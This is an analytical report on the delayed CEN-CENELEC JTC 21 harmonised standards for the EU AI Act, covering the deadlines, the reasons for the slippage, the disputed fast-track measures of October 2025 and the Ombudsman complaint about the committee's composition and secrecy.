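# The late harmonised standards for the EU AI Act: why CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 missed its deadlines and what followed

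## What the standards are for, and how their dates slipped

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations begin in stages. Among lawful products, high-risk AI systems face the strictest requirements. A system is high-risk either because it is used in one of the fields listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, law enforcement or critical infrastructure, or because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a machine or a medical device (Annex I). Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company or public body that develops a system and puts it on the market. The Act as first adopted gave providers until 2 August 2026 to comply for Annex III systems and until 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems.

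### How the Act divides the work

Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for the systems themselves: risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 requires the provider to run a quality management system. These articles are deliberately general. As the European Commission explained to the European Ombudsman during an inquiry into the transparency of AI standards, EU product legislation has since 1985 contained only "essential requirements", while European standards supply the technical detail.

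Article 15(5) of the Act requires a high-risk system to resist attempts by outsiders to alter its use, outputs or performance, but it doesn't specify how a provider should test for that. CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard), is much more detailed, at more than fifty pages. It distinguishes between poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause a mistake, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. For each of these, it sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the problem, followed by rules on testing.

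A harmonised standard is one that the standards bodies write at the Commission's request to help apply an EU law. The law presumes that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers, but only once the standard has been cited, meaning that its reference has been published in the EU's Official Journal. According to the European Commission's public guidance, this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts a system has to disprove its conformity.

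The standards are voluntary. A provider that doesn't use them must work out for itself how to meet the same obligations. Annex IV of the Act, in its 2024 text, requires such a provider to describe in detail the solutions it has adopted in place of harmonised standards. The provider also risks an authority interpreting the requirements differently. Under Article 43, providers of biometric systems may assess conformity themselves only if they have applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own substitute rules; otherwise an outside assessment body must do it.

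The presumption also covers only the requirements that the standard itself covers. Each harmonised standard has an Annex Z that matches its clauses to articles of the Act, and the Commission requires the drafters to list there whatever the standard leaves uncovered. When the Commission summarised the presumption in its 2025 request for standards, it mentioned only Articles 9 to 15, but in practice it has treated Article 17 the same way. It first checked whether ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on AI management, could give the presumption for Article 17, and concluded that it could not. It later cited a European standard for that article.

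### From request to citation

The Commission starts the process with a standardisation request, a decision that asks standards bodies to produce specific standards by a set date. The bodies can refuse. For the AI Act, the Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. A technical committee of experts appointed by the national bodies then drafts the standards. Commission officials attend as observers and advise on the law, but they do not write the text.

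When the committee considers a draft mature, it goes to public enquiry for about twelve weeks. The national bodies vote on it, and anyone in a member country may comment through the national body without belonging to it. The committee revises the draft in response to the comments, and the national bodies then hold a formal vote on the result. In October 2025 the Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC allowed the committee to skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025), but the first AI Act standard still went through a formal vote.

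After approval, CEN and CENELEC publish the standard and offer it to the Commission. Its AI Office, with help from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, checks the text against a list of criteria: whether it is consistent with the Act, whether it leaves room for arbitrary choices, and whether others could reproduce its tests. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it. A member state or the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission may have to restrict or withdraw the citation. In November 2025 the Commission committed to running these checks before public enquiry as well, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

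### The committee and its ten subjects

CEN and CENELEC set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021. Danish Standards, Denmark's national standards body, runs its secretariat. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for its plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025. Working groups draft the standards. One covers risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, another covers datasets and bias, a third writes a "trustworthiness framework", and a fourth writes the cybersecurity specifications.

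The Commission has asked this committee for standards on ten subjects:

1. risk management
2. governance and quality of datasets
3. record-keeping through logs
4. transparency and information for users
5. human oversight
6. accuracy
7. robustness
8. cybersecurity
9. quality management, including monitoring after a system is on the market
10. conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a system complies

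Technical documentation (Article 11) has no standard of its own, and the Commission wants the other standards to cover it. It also wants the standards on the ten subjects to form a coherent whole. A provider of a high-risk system has to satisfy all of Articles 9 to 15 at once, so a single finished standard is of limited help.

### Two requests and their deadlines

The Commission adopted the first request, C(2023)3215, on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. CEN and CENELEC accepted it and were due to deliver the standards in April 2025. A year into the work, *European AI standardization and the AI Act* (Hilding and Fischer, 2024), a presentation for Danish Standards, still gave early 2025 as the date for the standards.

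By September 2024 the two organisations were reporting "significant delays" in their half-yearly report to the Commission. They acknowledged the delays publicly in April 2025, telling Euronews that "based on the current project plans, the work will extend into 2026" (Kroet, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*). That same month ETUC, in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), expected drafts to enter public consultation one after another over the summer but warned that there would be delays. None of the requested standards reached public consultation that summer.

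Meanwhile, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), numbered C(2025)3871, replaced the earlier request with one aligned with the final text of the Act. It also set a new deadline because the matters were, in its words, "technically complex and novel". That deadline, 31 August 2025, was ten weeks after the decision's adoption and could never have been met. Even if every draft had entered a twelve-week enquiry on the day of adoption, the enquiries would have closed on 15 September, with comments, votes and publication still to come.

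The date is strange, but the decision is unambiguous. Article 1 sets 31 August 2025 as the deadline for the standards, and Article 3 sets the same day for the final report. The Euronews article had also given August 2025 as the scheduled date two months before the Commission adopted the decision, and a version of the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act* existed by then. A plausible explanation is that the Commission settled on the date early and did not revise it while the adoption dragged on. In September 2025, however, the secretary of JTC 21, Kim Skov Hilding, briefed national officials with slides, the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), that give the new deadline as August 2026. That may have been the committee's working target, since the high-risk rules were due to begin that month.

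### The first standard

The quality management standard, EN 18286, was the first of the requested texts to go to public enquiry, which ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. A formal vote followed and closed on 11 June, according to the project record for CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, reports that the standard was adopted on 12 July 2026 and cited by Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's publication notice, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, calls it the first standard in support of the Act.

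EN 18286 was adopted a little over 14 months after the first deadline, the end of April 2025, and cited 17 and a half months after it. The delays were a little over 10 months and 13 and a half months against the second deadline. The deadlines applied to adoption, so 14 months is the fairer figure for the committee's lateness, but a provider who wanted the presumption of conformity had to wait for the citation.

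CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard three weeks before 2 August 2026, when the high-risk rules were originally due to apply, and the Commission cited it 73 days after that date. Under the original timetable, providers would have had three weeks to read the standard before the rules applied, and no presumption of conformity for any of the ten subjects during the first ten weeks. Legislators had moved the date by then through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July and is reproduced by the Future of Life Institute in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

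The table below compares each deadline or forecast with what happened. The planned enquiry dates for individual drafts, including *prEN 18286* and *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228), come from CEN-CENELEC's project records. The date for prEN 18286, 10 September 2025, falls after both of the Commission's deadlines for the finished standard, so it must come from a schedule drawn up after CEN-CENELEC had given up on meeting them. The delays shown for these drafts therefore probably understate the slip from the first schedule.

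| Source of the date | What was due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Project record, prEN 18228 (risk management) | Public enquiry by 12 February 2025 | Enquiry opened 7 May 2026, almost 15 months late |
| First request, May 2023 | Standards on all ten subjects by April 2025 | None ready, and none yet in public enquiry |
| ETUC, April 2025 | Drafts in public enquiry over summer 2025 | First enquiry opened 30 October 2025 |
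| Project record, prEN 18282 (cybersecurity) | Public enquiry by 27 August 2025 | Enquiry opened 7 May 2026, over eight months late |
| Second request, June 2025 | Standards on all ten subjects by 31 August 2025 | First adoption 12 July 2026 |
| Project record, prEN 18286 (quality management) | Public enquiry by 10 September 2025 | Enquiry opened 30 October 2025, seven weeks late |
| JTC 21 secretary, September 2025 | First standards in the second half of 2026 | EN 18286 adopted 12 July 2026, as forecast |
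| AI Act, 2024 text | High-risk rules apply from 2 August 2026 | First citation 14 October 2026, after a new law had postponed the rules |

Only the secretary's forecast of September 2025 held, and he made it five months after the original deadline had passed.

### Where the other drafts stand

Two more drafts, on risk management and cybersecurity, reached public enquiry on 7 May 2026. For risk management, the Institute for Standardization of Serbia (2026) records a twelve-week ballot from that day, which would have ended on 30 July. The entry for DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists a German national enquiry on the German and English text from 11 September to 11 November 2026. The gap is hard to explain unless translation delayed the German enquiry. 11 November is the latest dated step for any of the unfinished standards.

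CEN-CENELEC forecasts that it will publish the cybersecurity standard on 12 January 2027 and the risk management standard on 30 March 2027. These dates could prove too early or too late. CEN-CENELEC once forecast 31 January 2027 for prEN 18286, but published that standard half a year earlier. EN 18286 took eight and a half months from the opening of its enquiry to adoption, and three more to citation. At that pace, CEN-CENELEC would adopt the cybersecurity and risk management standards in mid-January 2027, and the Commission would cite them in late April.

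The request expires on 28 February 2027, and as of early December 2026 the Commission appears not to have extended it. If the forecast for the risk management standard holds, CEN and CENELEC will publish it a month after the request expires, and every draft that has not yet finished its enquiry will come even later. The Commission has already replaced one request because of delays, and it will probably have to extend or replace this one.

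The latest general record of the remaining drafts is Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July 2026 data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body. It lists them all as "under development", but it uses the same label for the two drafts in enquiry, so it does not show whether any of the others had also reached enquiry. The December 2025 plans in the ETUC newsletter show what JTC 21 had expected for these drafts.

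| Draft | Subject | Plan in December 2025 | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management (Article 9) | Finished draft by mid-December | In enquiry from May 2026; German enquiry to 11 November 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Datasets (Article 10) | Working draft by early 2026 | Under development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias (Article 10) | Working draft by early 2026 | Under development, July 2026 |
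| prEN 18229-1 | Logging (Article 12) | Enquiry on 23 January 2026, in one text with transparency and oversight | Under development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency (Article 13) | Part of prEN 18229-1 | Under development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight (Article 14) | Part of prEN 18229-1 | Under development, July 2026 |
| No number in the July 2026 sheet | Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Enquiry on 11 February 2026, as prEN 18229-2 | Unclear |
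| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity (Article 15) | Comments resolved by end of January 2026 | In enquiry from May 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Enquiry by February 2026 | Under development, July 2026 |

In December 2025 the trustworthiness framework, prEN 18229, had two parts, one on logging, transparency and human oversight and one on accuracy and robustness. In May 2026 the draft on risk management still referred to the first part by its old title. By July JTC 21 had split that part into three and reassigned the number 18229-2 from accuracy and robustness to transparency. The Luxembourg sheet doesn't list the accuracy and robustness text, but it covers only the major projects, 17 of the 35 then under way, so that text may continue under another number.

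The standards on datasets and bias were furthest behind at the end of 2025. Neither had a complete working draft, and the newsletter still carried a call for contributions to the one on datasets.

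## Why the standards were late

The lag on datasets and bias fits JTC 21's own explanation for the delay, which is that nobody had written standards like these before. The committee's secretary made this point in slides that the Council of the EU circulated in September 2025, adding that the texts were highly complex, that consensus takes time and that many of the experts were new to drafting. Others involved put the blame elsewhere. The Commission found faults in the drafts, CEN and CENELEC want more realistic requests from the Commission, and some participants suspect large technology companies of stalling. These explanations overlap, but they imply different answers to whether a better-run committee would have delivered on time.

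### A subject without settled methods

Adam Leon Smith, who took part in the drafting, gives much the same reasons as the secretary. He adds that the standards organisations had limited resources and that the Commission was asking for standards in areas with "no existing state of the art".

Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that a standard has to describe a method that independent laboratories can apply with consistent results. Two laboratories that crush samples of the same cement, for example, should measure about the same strength. An AI model, however, can give different outputs for the same input. A laboratory can suppress the variation by fixing the random seeds, hardware and software versions, but the test then no longer resembles how people use the system. The standard therefore has to define how much variation is acceptable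 and how to measure it. Providers also update their models after testing, and many rely on data that somebody else collected.

A standard for all sectors also can't set a single acceptable error rate, because a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. The Commission nevertheless wanted precise, verifiable requirements that applied across sectors. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Joint Research Centre, concedes that standards might not be able to prescribe accuracy metrics or oversight measures for every system. It asks instead for strict rules on how a provider must choose and justify its own metrics and thresholds, and such rules are probably harder to agree on than a number.

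The Act also covers fundamental rights. In *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors corporate lobbying, Natalia Giorgi of ETUC says that harmonised standards had previously dealt only with product safety. She asks how anyone can translate human rights into technical terms.

The order in which the drafts advanced partly supports this explanation. The quality management standard, which mostly covers internal company procedures, came first. In September 2025 ETUC reported that a working group had split the trustworthiness standard in two because accuracy and robustness, the parts most dependent on test methods, had fallen behind. The risk management standard fits less well, because it is also largely procedural but its draft reached public enquiry six months after the quality management draft.

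The volume of comments may have contributed to the delay. The working group had to process more than 1,300 comments on an internal draft on risk management and more than 1,100 on another on quality management. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith calls JTC 21 the largest and most inclusive committee that anyone in the field has seen, and describes heated disputes over its working methods and governance. But an officer of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. An expert from a non-profit organisation needed nine months to get access to the documents.

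### Drafts that did not fit the Act

In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen officials from the European Commission and its Joint Research Centre reviewed all the draft standards. The Commission told the Ombudsman that the main problems were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

These are serious faults to find so late. A working group can fix a badly worded clause in one round of comments, but changing what each standard covers can mean moving text between documents and checking every cross-reference. JTC 21 was still making such changes after the deadline. Besides splitting the trustworthiness standard, it moved the catalogue of risks out of the risk management standard into a separate document.

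The Commission says that the review clarified what it expected, which suggests that some drafters were still unsure of this 21 months after the request. They already had guidance from the Joint Research Centre, which had called in its brief for precise requirements and for standards that complemented each other. The European Commission (2025) also said, in written answers to Corporate Europe Observatory, that it was involved "much more than usual". By late 2024 the committee had most of the advice it needed, but only a few months left to act on it.

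The longest-running mismatch concerned ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management. The Commission, which rejected the standard for Article 17, objected that it deals with risks to an organisation and its objectives, while the Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the standard, a company that sells software for screening job applicants could weigh the danger of unfair rejections against the profit from a cheaper product. Under the Act, the harm to applicants counts regardless of what the company gains.

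The two texts also differ in aim, since ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organisation should manage its work with AI, whereas Article 17 requires a quality management system that makes the provider's products comply with the Act. Smith notes a more practical obstacle in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation select from a list of controls, and a harmonised standard may not leave the provider that sort of choice.

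The AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the Act. In October 2024, 17 months after the Commission's request, JTC 21 approved a project for a new standard, the future EN 18286. An expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that the committee agreed to go through ISO/IEC 42001 line by line, departing from it only where the Act required.

### Suspicions of deliberate delay

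Corporate Europe Observatory says the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. One expert described "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use the international standard, which a Microsoft employee had edited. Some interviewees suggested that the companies might be deliberately causing delays because they preferred to keep the work at the global level.

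There is good evidence that companies pressed for reuse. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 at the time, said that global players want European standards to be as close as possible to international ones. *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*, a position paper from the German digital industry association Bitkom, calls for "recourse to existing industry practices wherever possible".

The evidence of intent is thin, since Corporate Europe Observatory cites no document or named witness. A simpler explanation for the companies' behaviour is that a firm already following ISO/IEC 42001 saves money if Europe accepts it. Quick acceptance would have suited that firm better than a long argument. Some of the 17 months also passed before the international standard came out in December 2023 and before the AI Office gave its view. A more decisive committee might still have started sooner, since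 the Joint Research Centre had pointed out in 2023 that international work and the Act differed in important ways.

The dispute also concerned the only standard JTC 21 has finished, so it can't explain why the others are later still. Corporate Europe Observatory describes a related dispute over the international definition of risk, which bears on the risk management standard, but doesn't estimate how much time it took. Other critics of industry influence worry mainly about the content of standards. In the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, academics propose that the Commission preside over the drafting of standards for digital laws, so that powerful companies have less room to exploit the process, but they don't allege delay.

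### Whether any committee could have met the date

The best test is how long European standards usually take. CEN-CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe’s Prosperity*, a 2026 policy brief, puts the average at 6.1 years from the preparation of a request to citation. The Commission takes 1.7 years to prepare and adopt the request. Drafting takes 3.1 years for a standard that the European committees write themselves and 4.4 years for one based on international work. Citation takes another 1.2 years. The table compares these 2024 averages with the AI Act's timetable and with EN 18286.

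| Stage | Average for a home-grown harmonised standard | Time allowed for the AI Act standards | Time taken for EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From request to adoption | 3.1 years | 1.9 years | 3.1 years |
| From adoption to citation | 1.2 years | 1.3 years | 0.3 years |
| Total | 4.3 years | 3.2 years | 3.4 years |

JTC 21 delivered its first standard in almost exactly the average time, but 14 months late, because the Commission had allowed that much less than the average. That is a respectable result for a committee full of newcomers working on a new subject. Work on the other nine subjects has now taken longer than the average.

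CEN and CENELEC blame much of the usual delay on the extra checks that harmonised standards go through, because ordinary European standards take only 2.6 years to draft. But among standards developed in Europe, harmonised ones take only about half a year longer than ordinary ones, and even 2.6 years would have been too long. There is also little sign that wider reuse of international standards would have saved time, since harmonised standards based on them take over a year longer on average than those developed in Europe.

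EN 18286 is the best evidence that JTC 21 could have worked faster than the average, since the standard reached adoption about 21 months after the committee approved the project. If the project had started in May 2023 and kept the same pace, it would have finished in February 2025, two months before the deadline. The Joint Research Centre also traced the early delays to something within the committee's control. Its 2024 brief said that agreement on new projects and their scope had often been difficult, "testing the limits of decision-making processes", and urged the participants to keep "non-productive delays" to a minimum.

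But EN 18286 had advantages that a project begun in May 2023 would have lacked. Its drafters could work from the final text of the Act and a published international standard. Drafters starting in 2023 would have been working from a bill that legislators were still changing, and would have had to revise their draft when the final text arrived in mid-2024, nine months before the deadline. In 2025 the secretariat also shortened its administrative processing times and added resources.

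The critics' case is even weaker for the other standards. CEN-CENELEC expects to publish the risk management standard at the end of March 2027. Even if better management had saved as much time on it as the quality management standard lost before work began, 17 months, it would have come out in October 2025, half a year late. A better-run committee could perhaps have delivered the quality management standard on time and would have shortened the other delays, but it is very unlikely that any committee could have delivered standards on all ten subjects by April 2025.

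Other European standards have also been late. Smith recalls that the revision of the cement standard EN 197-1 has dragged on for more than a decade, that harmonised standards for medical devices came late, and that machinery standards went through several waves of withdrawals and delays. In his words, "one might also imagine that AI is a little 'harder' than cement." The comparison is loose, because the cement committee was revising an existing standard, which the industry can keep using in the meantime. Still, the methods for testing cement were settled long ago. The European system is slow even with familiar products, so the novelty of AI can't be the whole reason for JTC 21's delay.

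Responsibility for the date is harder to assign. The European Commission says in its public guidance that CEN and CENELEC are responsible for planning the standards, and they accepted the request in 2023 when they could have refused it. But the Commission set the date and knew how long standards took on average. On 23 June 2025, it published an evaluation of the standardisation system in which it called the six-year average "much too slow". On the same day, it adopted the second AI request, with its impossible deadline.

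### Lessons on planning and staffing

CEN and CENELEC ask the Commission to adopt standardisation requests faster, talk to the standards bodies earlier and set realistic mandates. For the AI Act, a realistic mandate would have made more difference than earlier talks. The Commission had been in contact with the standards bodies since it proposed the Act in April 2021, and JTC 21 had existed for almost two years when the request came.

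The secretary of JTC 21 asked the national bodies to support their new experts and to send only high-quality comments that reflect a national consensus. The national bodies would then settle some disagreements before they reached the European working groups, which had to resolve more than a thousand comments on a single draft. Bisconti and Galisai would also narrow the task by having the general standards define processes, families of tests and the form of the evidence, and leaving performance thresholds to later sector-specific standards. They would also copy or cite international clauses wherever these fit the Act, and JTC 21 did something close to this with EN 18286.

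Planners also need to leave time after adoption. *Making digital regulation work*, an article about interviews with 23 AI providers, puts the time needed to implement a single technical standard at 6 to 12 months. If JTC 21 had met its deadline in April 2025 and citation had taken the average 1.2 years, providers would have gained the presumption of conformity in July 2026, a few weeks before the high-risk rules were due to apply. They could have prepared from the published text before then, but without knowing whether the Commission would accept it.

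In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on standardisation. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomes the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, an organisation that promotes open source, and criticises the present system for adapting poorly to fast-moving technologies, especially software. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), the changes would include clearer deadlines and wider use of specifications from outside the system, and would cut the average time to set a standard from six years to four.

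Even that might not have been enough for the AI Act. If the reform shortened every stage equally, drafting would take about two years and citation a little over nine months. A request made in May 2023 would then have led to cited standards in March 2026, less than five months before the high-risk rules were originally due to start. If the Commission had waited for the final text in July 2024 to make its request, the standards would have been cited in May 2027, nine months after the rules were due to start.

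## The dispute over speeding up the drafting

In autumn 2025 the Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC, which supervise JTC 21, changed the committee's procedure twice in just over two weeks to try to recover some of the lost time. Several people who were leading the drafting objected. By then the European Ombudsman had opened an inquiry into a related complaint that companies dominate the committee and that it works in secret.

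### What the Technical Boards changed

On 30 September the Boards addressed workload by ceasing to register new projects with no direct link to the Commission's request, according to ETUC's November newsletter. A working group can take on such a project only after its requested standards have gone through public enquiry and it has dealt with the comments. The freeze applied only to new registrations, and in December the working group responsible for the delayed trustworthiness standards still had five other projects in progress, including guidelines on the environmental impact of AI.

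The package of 14 to 16 October went further by allowing JTC 21 to publish a standard straight after a positive enquiry, without the usual revision and formal vote. The committee would deal with the enquiry comments in the next version, which CEN-CENELEC said it would begin preparing immediately after publication. If a company pointed out an unworkable test during the enquiry, the test might therefore still appear in the published standard.

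The Boards also asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive these texts "for information and final comments" before the usual public enquiry. The law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) lists the subjects of the fast-tracked drafts as trustworthiness, datasets and bias. The Boards wanted the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

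At its November plenary meeting in Copenhagen, JTC 21 saw a new timetable with strict time limits on resolving comments. Commission officials supported the Boards' measures and blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. If they were right, the freeze on new projects made sense because it kept scarce experts on the requested standards. The drafting group could concentrate that expertise but not increase it, since its members were already doing the work.

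### The arguments in October 2025

The Boards justified the measures on grounds of urgency. The Commission later told the Ombudsman that it had urged CEN and CENELEC to act on the delays. CEN and CENELEC called their measures "exceptional and temporary" and stressed that the public enquiry would stay open to everyone. They also said they had consulted the organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental interests in standardisation, but did not say whether those organisations agreed.

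Leaders of several of the AI standards projects asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the consensus process, in a letter that the regulatory news service MLex published on 23 October (*Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process*, 2025). They argued that handing the drafts to handpicked experts broke the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation. Committee members also warned of "serious unintended consequences", CMS reports. These objections carry some weight because the Boards needed the same people to finish the standards.

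Whether the measures broke the rules is less clear. The internal regulations that CEN and CENELEC cited to the Ombudsman describe a public enquiry followed by a formal vote, but CMS says they relied on existing rules to shorten the procedure. According to MLex's summary, the project leaders' complaint about the rules concerned the drafting group. The drafting group was also the bigger change for them, because a working group that may only comment on a nearly finished text has much less influence than one that writes it.

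Skipping the formal vote matters most to groups outside the national bodies. ETUC and ANEC, the European consumer organisation for standardisation, sit in technical committees only as observers. According to a CEN and CENELEC presentation (2026), such organisations can comment at enquiry and during the formal vote, and can submit an opinion that all voters see while the ballot is open. Without a formal vote, they lose the second chance to comment. ETUC's newsletter nevertheless reported the measures and the experts' concerns without taking a side.

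The decision also caused problems abroad. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU AI standard setters’ pause of consensus process has international fallout* that ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations, rejected parallel development of two standards needed for the AI Act. The United States and other countries opposed CEN's leadership of the work. In the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Brussels regulatory assertiveness collides with standards development process diplomacy*, Peter F. Brown feared a bad precedent. He argued that China would sometimes like to copy the European strategy and use the EU's own arguments to promote Chinese standards. He also warned that companies working across borders would face diverging benchmarks.

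Some cooperation continued. In December ETUC still listed a classification of AI methods that JTC 21 was developing jointly with ISO and IEC, and an ISO-led standard on logging was out for comment. The refusal probably did little to slow JTC 21, because harmonised standards based on international work take longer on average than those developed in Europe. Companies that sell both inside and outside Europe have more reason to worry, because they may have to follow two sets of standards.

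### What came of the measures

JTC 21 did not use the shortcut for its first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, which went to a formal vote that closed in June 2026. The result must have been positive, since CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard a month later, but CEN-CENELEC's catalogue record has no vote counts for the enquiry or the formal vote. The working group had agreed unanimously on the enquiry draft on 14 October 2025, the first day of the meeting at which the Boards relaxed the procedure.

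The shortcut was open only to drafts that had passed their enquiry, so either EN 18286 failed its enquiry or the committee chose to revise the text first. A change in the standard's stated scope suggests some revision. The enquiry draft addressed "organizations that provide AI systems", while the later catalogue entry adds that the standard is primarily for those providing high-risk systems.

The formal vote closed 20 weeks after the enquiry did. If JTC 21 had skipped the vote, and CEN and CENELEC had adopted the enquiry draft within a month, as they did after the vote, EN 18286 would have been ready in late February 2026. Providers would then have had more than five months to read it before the high-risk rules were originally due to apply, rather than three weeks. This substantial gain is the best argument for skipping the vote, although the standard would still have been almost ten months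 late.

None of the requested standards has yet come out by the shorter route, since the only one finished, EN 18286, went through a formal vote. The drafts on risk management and cybersecurity, which entered enquiry in May 2026, could still take it. But CEN-CENELEC forecasts about eight months from the opening of the enquiry to publication for cybersecurity and almost eleven for risk management. EN 18286 took eight and a half months with the vote, so CEN-CENELEC does not seem to expect to skip it for these drafts.

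The drafting group has produced less. In December 2025 ETUC wrote that the trustworthiness standards were "significantly speeding up". A year later, with less than a month left in the Boards' target quarter, none of the fast-tracked drafts had been published. The two drafts that advanced in May, on risk management and cybersecurity, were not among the subjects CMS lists as fast-tracked.

One possible reason is that the measures were softened. After the experts complained, the chair of JTC 21 worked with the convenors and project leaders on a plan to carry out the Boards' decisions while taking the complaints into account. The group may have had less freedom than the Boards intended. No standard has been published without a formal vote, so the objectors' fear of weaker standards remains untested.

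### Who sits on the committee

The complaint about corporate dominance predates the October measures. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory published a count of JTC 21's members, which Kroet (2025) summarised for Euronews in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*. Of the 143 members, 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55%. Civil society made up 9%.

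In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission cited a different figure. According to a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts.

Both figures could be right. Corporate Europe Observatory counted consultants with business, reasoning that they may work for corporate clients. The questionnaire asked working group participants which interests they represented, and a self-employed consultant could plausibly have answered "independent". If the 24 consultants in the first count were counted outside business, the business share would fall from 55% to 38%, and everyone else would make up 62%. The Commission's figure also combines groups with very different interests, so a majority of "civil society, public authorities, academics and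 independents" is compatible with a civil society share of 9%.

Neither count measures influence, because the national bodies cast the votes and a handful of experts may do most of the writing. Outsiders can't settle the matter because the questionnaire results are on CEN-CENELEC's restricted platform. The platform's member list shows which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them.

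The Commission also defended a strong role for industry, arguing that drafting needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the finished standards. These are good reasons to include companies, but they don't determine how many should take part or justify keeping their identities from the public.

ETUC and ANEC have mostly tried to change the balance from inside the committee. ETUC and Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, started the inclusiveness task group in January 2023. ETUC chairs the group, and ANEC now provides a co-chair. After the survey, the group proposed measures to widen participation. ANEC has experts in all the working groups, and in October 2025 it presented a checklist for judging whether the AI standards protect consumers and fundamental rights.

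A slow process is an obstacle for organisations like these. The Commission's 2025 evaluation of the standardisation system, as summarised in its reply, lists the length of the work and the cost of taking part among their main difficulties. EU operating grants average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC, and this money must support their standardisation work on every subject. A large company can more easily keep an expert on a committee for another year. Faster drafting could therefore help organisations such as ANEC and ETUC, provided they kept their chances to comment.

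### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025, relying on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in access to them. The organisation concluded that the Commission should impose rules on JTC 21 similar to those for its own expert groups. It wanted the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the committee's minutes and working documents made public. It also wanted a better balance of interests among the members.

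The Commission rejected the comparison. Members of its expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and it argued that such a rule would exclude every company that provides AI systems. This is a fair objection to copying the rule in full, but a company's expert could disclose their employer and still take part. The Commission also argued that the judgments do not cover drafts or minutes, because a standard becomes part of EU law only once it has been cited. It said that releasing these documents would also harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests.

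The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted in her letter of 30 April 2026 that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). She asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission had to require more openness.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. The official summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), credits the Commission with concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and with a meaningful review of the finished standards. She also encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the outcome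 on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The Commission can cite the decision as evidence that its oversight was adequate, and Corporate Europe Observatory can cite it in support of its main point about secrecy. But the Ombudsman asked the Commission only to encourage the standards bodies, which falls well short of the binding rules sought in the complaint.

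### Whether openness costs time

Both disputes raise the question of whether an open process delays standards or saves time by catching faults that would later lead to rejection.

Open drafting takes time. In December 2025 the working group on risk management was still going through over 400 requests for reconsideration, even though it had set aside the catalogue of risks to finish sooner. The new time limits address this problem while leaving the group in charge of the text.

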